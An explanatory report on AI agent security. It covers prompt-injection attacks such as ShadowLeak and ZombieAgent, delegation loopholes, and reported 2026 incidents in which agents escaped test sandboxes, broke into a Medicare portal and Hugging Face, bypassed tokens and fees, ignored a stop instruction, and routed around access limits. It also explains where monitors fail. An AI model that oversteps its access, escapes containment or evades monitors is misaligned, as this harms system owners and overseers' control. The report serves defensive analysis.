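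An agent can get around its own permissions by delegating part of a task to another agent, called a sub-agent. For example, an agent that may not issue payments can ask one that may, and the payment service will accept the request because the second agent is authorised. This is another confused deputy problem, in which one agent misuses another's privileges. Li and colleagues add that sub-agents often see only part of the context and pass results through shared folders, so one agent can trigger another's actions with no clear record of who authorised them. A harness could attach the original user's permissions to every request, but Li and colleagues report that the common frameworks for building agents still lack thorough controls on delegation.

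Human approval also covers less when several agents are involved. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, imagine an approval screen that shows only the first agent's general intention. Other agents then call a payment service and modify a financial database, actions the person has not approved. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to draw up their list of threats, so this example is a plausible weakness rather than one reported from a system in use.

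### Updates to the model and harness

Replacing an agent's model can change its behavior even if its permissions stay the same. If the new model is better at working around obstacles, it may find a route that the old one never tried, much as Microsoft's Azure agent rebuilt a login procedure when its token expired. Tests that showed the agent staying within its task with the old model don't establish that it will do so with the new one, even in the same sandbox.

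Harness updates can replace a security control. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, a second model took over approvals from the user. A security review that assumed a person would see each shell command was then out of date for the default settings.

Cyera's *What Happens in the Sandbox Doesn’t Stay in the Sandbox* (2026), a Black Hat diary by an employee of that security company, makes the general claim that "containment does not fail; it expires". According to the diary, a barrier holds until the software behind it changes, and AI systems now change weekly. The diarist discloses that Cyera sells a product based on this idea.

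Refusing updates also leaves an agent exposed. OpenClaw accumulated over 100 CVEs between its release in November 2025 and May 2026, including five critical and 41 high-severity ones. A team that kept the version it had tested would have kept flaws that any attacker could look up. Cursor didn't fix two of Pillar's findings until version 3.0.0, so a company that stayed on version 2 would still have those flaws.

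In SC Media, Pillar's chief executive, Ziv Karliner, recommends repeating the relevant tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions change materially. Few teams that release weekly could afford a human red team each time. Automated tests are cheaper, but Nasr and colleagues found that a fixed set of old attacks tends to make a defence look stronger than it is. It would probably be realistic to run automated tests on every release and bring in a human red team when the agent gains access to something valuable.

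### How common are planted instructions on the web?

Exposure can grow even if nobody touches the agent, because the content it reads changes. In April 2026, Google published a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The search had three stages:

1. Software looked for familiar phrases, such as instructions addressed to any AI reading the page.
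2. Google's Gemini model judged what each passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
3. People reviewed the results.

The later stages were necessary because most of the initial matches came from harmless pages, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection.

Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or requests that AI agents stay away. Google found a small number meant to steal data and some meant to delete a visitor's files. These were mostly crude, and Google saw few signs that attackers had adopted the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

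Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of cases behind this figure or say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot. If the February snapshot contained more pages, that could account for some of the increase.

The search could miss unusual wording, and the archive excludes most social media and everything behind a login. It also excludes private email, where an attacker can write to one chosen victim. The study is good evidence that people are trying these attacks on the open web, and that few were doing it well in early 2026. It doesn't show how often agents obeyed. Google expects the attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers are automating their work.

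### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

Fixing a flaw doesn't always stop attackers from using the same method again. In June 2025 the security company Radware reported a flaw, called ShadowLeak, in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that could search a user's Gmail. An attacker sent an email containing almost invisible instructions. When the agent read the inbox, it added private information to a web address and opened that address, which sent the information to the attacker. The user didn't have to click anything. OpenAI patched the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

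OpenAI's fix allowed ChatGPT to open URLs only exactly as it received them, with nothing added. According to the Ars Technica article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, Radware revived the attack "with modest effort" by supplying a complete set of ready-made URLs. The agent then leaked the data one character at a time by choosing which of them to open.

Radware named the variant ZombieAgent partly because it could persist. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* describes how the researchers got ChatGPT to save the attacker's rules in its long-term memory, after which it kept leaking data in new conversations without another email. OpenAI patched this in December 2025. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that the agent can now open a link from an email only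 under narrower conditions, for instance if the link is already in a well-known public index.

The first fix removed one way of writing data into an address but left the agent free to contact the attacker's server. The second restricts which servers the agent can contact, so it should stop more variants of the attack, including some that nobody has invented yet.

In both attacks, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's firewall had no traffic to block and the user's computer showed no sign of a breach. A company that connects its mailbox to a hosted agent therefore can't rely on its own network's egress controls and depends on the vendor's.

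### Must defenders always lose ground?

The Ars Technica article predicts that this cycle of fixes and variants will continue indefinitely, as it has with SQL injection. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) likewise describes indirect injection as a problem that nobody can "solve" and then leave behind. The comparison with SQL injection may be too hopeful, because SQL injection, unlike prompt injection, has a reliable remedy. If an attacker needs only one open path, and each repair closes one while each connector adds dozens, defenders who fix paths one at a time will fall behind.

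Teams can control the sources and ways out instead of blocking each path separately. In the earlier example, the chat service added one private source, one source of untrusted content and one way out. This raised the number of paths from 24 to 60, but the number of things to control rose only from nine to 12. If the chat software lets the agent post only in channels without outside guests, it closes all 20 direct routes to a stranger that end in a chat message, including any the team hasn't thought of.

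Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container with restricted file and network access. Comparing the two gives a rough measure of how much protection such outer limits add. The table shows how many of 16 attacks succeeded at least once in three tries.

| Target of the attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected files, settings and secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 |
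| Outside web addresses and message recipients | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The way the agent calls tools and loads code | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 | 2 | 2 |

NemoClaw's restrictions stopped five attacks that worked on OpenClaw. Four involved protected files, settings and secrets, and one involved outside web addresses. The restrictions did not protect users who share an agent from one another, because nothing inside the container kept their conversations apart. All four agents in the study let one user obtain another's data and could send messages to people they had no reason to contact. Pirch and colleagues think that established methods from operating systems, such as separating each user's processes, could prevent many of these failures. They tested the agents with the recommended default settings, and a careful administrator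 might be able to make them more secure.

So the pessimists are right that some attack paths will remain, but it may still be possible to limit the damage. A limit on data, credentials or destinations works even against undiscovered paths, provided that it covers everything that acts on the agent's output. Pillar's cases show how easily a vendor can make that coverage too narrow. The limit also has to stay in place, and companies usually loosen it to add new features. A new connector, for example, needs a credential and a permitted address, and granting either increases the maximum damage a compromised agent could do. The company makes most of these decisions itself, so it has more control over the maximum damage than over the number of ways an attacker could cause it.

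Li and colleagues suggest several fixed limits, including a cap on how often an agent may do something sensitive. If a support agent can issue at most ten refunds a day of up to $50 each, an attacker who takes it over by an unknown route can steal no more than $500 a day through refunds. The cap works even if nobody detects the attack, but it also blocks legitimate refunds after the tenth. Li and colleagues concede that very detailed permissions are hard to write, check and maintain at scale. They suggest starting from the roles that companies already define for employees and adding a ceiling on total risk.

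Some harm can occur without exceeding any such ceiling. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys from one supplier when another offers the same quality for less. Even if planted text caused the choice, the account, supplier and amount were all permitted.

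## What have incidents shown about detecting and repairing failures?

When an agent exceeds its limits, or does harm within them, the damage depends on how soon someone notices and how much they can undo. Most of the detailed accounts of such incidents from 2026 come from AI laboratories testing their own models, often without the usual safeguards. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, all published between 21 July and 5 August.

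These cases can't show how often a customer's agent would misbehave, because OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in one test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. The cases are better evidence about detection, because a company with hundreds of agents also collects more records than its staff can read.

### A deleted production database

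The best-known failure in ordinary use came earlier, in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a development task. In their survey of agent products, Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox configured so broadly that the agent could write to production systems as well as to its test copy. They don't report how long it took anyone to notice or what Replit changed.

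People usually notice soon when a live application loses its database, so detecting the failure may have been easier than repairing it. Recovery depends on whether a copy exists that the agent could not also delete.

### Eighty-three days to report the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had been given a harmless task, which TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* describes as finding public data on per-person spending in Victoria on medicines for skin conditions. The agent was part of an internal test, had access to the live web and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models.

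Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health agency. It then found a flaw in the Medicare portal that let it run instructions on the server without an account. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, or that it had kept its access.

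| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, sees the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw |

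OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The company attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

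None of OpenAI's controls stopped the agent or raised an alarm at the time. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. The company was also reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and adding monitoring during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

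The first report of an incident may be incomplete if it is made early. OpenAI had to expand its apology after finding that another model had extracted information about a fire-history database in New South Wales. Kwon still concluded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". That seems right for the owner of a vulnerable system, who can start fixing the flaw before anyone knows everything the agent did.

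### What Anthropic found in its own records

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as well as some of OpenAI's research systems. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests.

Anthropic's agents had permission to attack a fictional machine and recover a secret from it. Their prompts stated that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open. The agents gained access to real systems in three incidents, which involved six test runs.

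The earliest of these incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped the tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search found a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

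Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check the network isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model look for a way out under close supervision.

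The company also changed its prompts, which should now tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying that there is none. A model told it has no internet access may mistake a real website for part of the simulation.

Anthropic then extended its search to tests that used the live web on purpose and to its own staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

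- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a token or a fee to reach data
- using link shorteners to evade limits in a tool that fetches web pages

The company reports minimal real-world effects and considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins.

In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted an invented sighting to the police. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

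Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 8 October, after a technical check, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

In another test, the same model did have an instruction to stop before the final submission. It submitted the form anyway, several times, because it predicted that one more confirmation page would follow. Software that blocked the submission would have prevented this, but a better-worded prompt would not have.

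After these findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, access stays off until the company has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work. This measure would not have covered every case. A researcher at Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5 for work, outside any evaluation, when the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gives each visitor an access token. The model used one to query the underlying database without paying. This case resembles what could happen at an ordinary company more than any other in the October disclosure.

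### Why did nobody notice sooner?

In all of the laboratories' cases, the relevant records existed, but nobody had read them until a later review. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back over what it described as billions of runs, and Anthropic found its incidents in stored transcripts.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare events. A team that reads one transcript in ten at random has a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six runs from the July disclosure. Reading half would reduce that chance to under 2 percent, but people can't read half of 141,000 transcripts, so automated monitors have to review them.

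Monitoring can only detect failures in the agents it covers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That monitoring includes improvements based on the incident, so the system OpenAI had in July would probably have done worse.

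Monitoring a model's written reasoning may also miss a plan to break a rule. Early research suggests that a model may leave out such a plan when it writes its reasoning, and OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about how well such monitoring works, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*.

An internal OpenAI team saw some of the warning signs in late May, when it observed agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. An alert on 19 July led to the full investigation. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it publicly, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

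Alerts can also reach the right person and be wrongly dismissed. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss.

A monitor that judges one action at a time can also miss a violation spread across several actions. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI agent that was told to report its results only in the company's Slack. The agent spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Each command could look acceptable on its own, but the sequence was plainly an attempt to get around a restriction. A reviewer such as auto mode may therefore need a second monitor that examines the whole session.

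### What did the repairs cost?

OpenAI's August update says the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and moving staff to security, safety and alignment work. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it ran smaller tests. Some other research was slowly resuming, and some still needed upgrades. OpenAI acknowledges significant costs and delays to its frontier research but does not say how many staff it moved or how much money the response cost.

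Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts estimated the investigation of the incident used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing power. It also reports that the new controls add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training. The added computing may eventually cost more than the one-time investigation because it recurs in every run.

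OpenAI would probably have spent some of this money even without the Hugging Face incident. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, and they are also meant to prepare for its more capable Astra models.

Anthropic's figures also need careful reading, because the effort they describe began in April, before the company knew of any break-in. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. By early summer most teams had met the targets for returning to their normal work. The effort overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside firms, where the break-ins occurred. After July the company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some remained paused at the end of August.

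Neither company has shown that prevention would have been cheaper. Karliner concedes in SC Media that nobody knows what preventing the OpenAI incident would have cost. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents still got out through flaws that nobody knew about, and finding those in advance could have taken a great deal of work. The comparison is easy for the Claude break-ins, because testing the network connection before each run would have cost very little.

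### How do SANS and AWS advise teams to respond?

Help Net Security describes guidance from SANS and AWS for companies that already run agents. It covers detection, containment and recovery, as well as denying tool calls by default.

Detecting failures starts with a baseline of what the agent normally does. Security software trained on human activity is poorly suited to this because it treats a coding agent that starts many processes at once as suspicious, even when nothing is wrong. The guidance recommends recording each agent's traffic, its sequences of calls and how often it uses each resource. It also recommends starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before adjusting alerts.

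Help Net Security points out that those agents are running during the month it takes to collect the baseline data. Any problem that has already started could also be recorded as normal. OpenAI's agents first got unauthorised internet access in late May, so a baseline from June could have included that access. Replacing the model may also change the agents' normal behaviour, and a team that does so every two months would spend half its time collecting a new baseline.

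The guidance measures exposure in "attack surface minutes", the time during which an attacker could exploit a weakness before controls contain it. In the Medicare case, 87 days, or about 125,000 minutes, passed between the breach and 14 September, when Services Australia's repairs were under way. Anyone else who found the flaw during that time could have used it. The measure helps a team decide where to replace weekly scans with continuous monitoring, but it doesn't measure damage, since an agent can do all its harm in the first minute.

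For that reason the guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a support agent normally reads 40 customer records a day, and the team sets the limit at 200. If an attacker makes it read ten records a second, the breaker stops it after 20 seconds. If the system instead alerts a person who takes 30 minutes to decide, the agent can read 18,000 records in that time. The breaker will also sometimes stop a legitimate job, such as an unusually large report at the end of the month.

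For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The company eventually wants to automate shutdown for severe cases. Anthropic's classifier already acts before the tool call runs, so it is the only one of these responses that can prevent a harmful single-step action.

Containment, under the guidance, should happen on four layers at once:

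- revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions
- block its outgoing connections
- disable its tools and freeze its current state
- restrict access to data and increase logging

If a team revokes an agent's credentials but leaves the network open, the agent may get new ones, as Microsoft's Azure agent did, or finish sending out data it has already read. If the team blocks the network but leaves the credentials valid, the agent can still delete records on internal systems.

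OpenAI's security team first responded in early July by removing exposed credentials, blocking one known route and rebuilding the affected service. The tests resumed, but by 8 July agents had regained internet access by another route.

Stopping an agent suddenly can also do harm. An agent suspended halfway through moving customer accounts may leave some in the old system and some in the new. Karliner recommends that teams practise before deployment how to revoke credentials and shut down workloads, and that a named person be responsible for alerts. Practising would show which jobs the agent can't safely stop partway through.

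For recovery, the guidance calls for backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. If one credential covers both a database and its backups, an agent that deletes the database can delete the backups too. Even a safe backup lacks any changes made after it. If a company backs up its database at midnight and an agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., 15 hours of changes are lost unless the company logs them separately.

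Teams should also store every prompt, tool call and response where nobody can edit them, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Karliner adds that the logs should include attempted and blocked actions as well as successful ones. Repeated blocked attempts, like the near misses that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic, can warn a team before one succeeds.

### Which incidents would these measures have changed?

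The table applies the main measures to four of the incidents. The entries are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody has rerun the incidents with the measures in place.

| Incident | Tighter limits on access | Automatic stop | Backups out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's database deletion | Would have prevented it | Probably too late | Would have limited the loss |
| Claude's break-ins | Would have prevented them | Would have prevented or shortened them | No effect |
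| Medicare breach | Would have prevented it, at the cost of live web research | Might have prevented or shortened it | No effect |
| False police tip | Would have prevented it | Probably no effect | No effect |

Restricting access works best, but how much it interferes with an agent's work varies. Replit's agent didn't need the production database for a development task, and the Claude agents didn't need the internet to attack a fictional machine, so those restrictions wouldn't have interfered with either task. The Medicare agent had to search the web. A list of approved sites might well have included the government's own statistics portal, and the agent would still have attacked it. Only saved copies of web pages would have been safe, and they might not have contained the answer.

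An automatic stop works best when a failure takes several steps. The Medicare agent tried one agency, failed, looked for a flaw in another agency's portal and then read files on the server, so a monitor had several chances to intervene. But deleting a database may take only one command, and the police tip took one submission. Comparing the tip with the agent's usual behavior would hardly have flagged it as unusual, because the agent visited random web pages.

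A rule against submitting forms would have stopped the tip, but it would also stop an agent from booking an appointment or filing a support request. A team could instead require approval for each submission if the agent submits only a few forms a day.

Backups help only with the deletion. They cannot withdraw a false statement from a police system or undo the disclosure of data to a stranger. When the harm is outside the company's own systems, the remaining remedy is to tell the affected party quickly. Complete logs, which the guidance emphasizes, matter more here than their background role suggests. They did not prevent any of these incidents, but Services Australia had not detected the intrusion and learned which flaw to repair only because OpenAI had kept a record of what its agent did.
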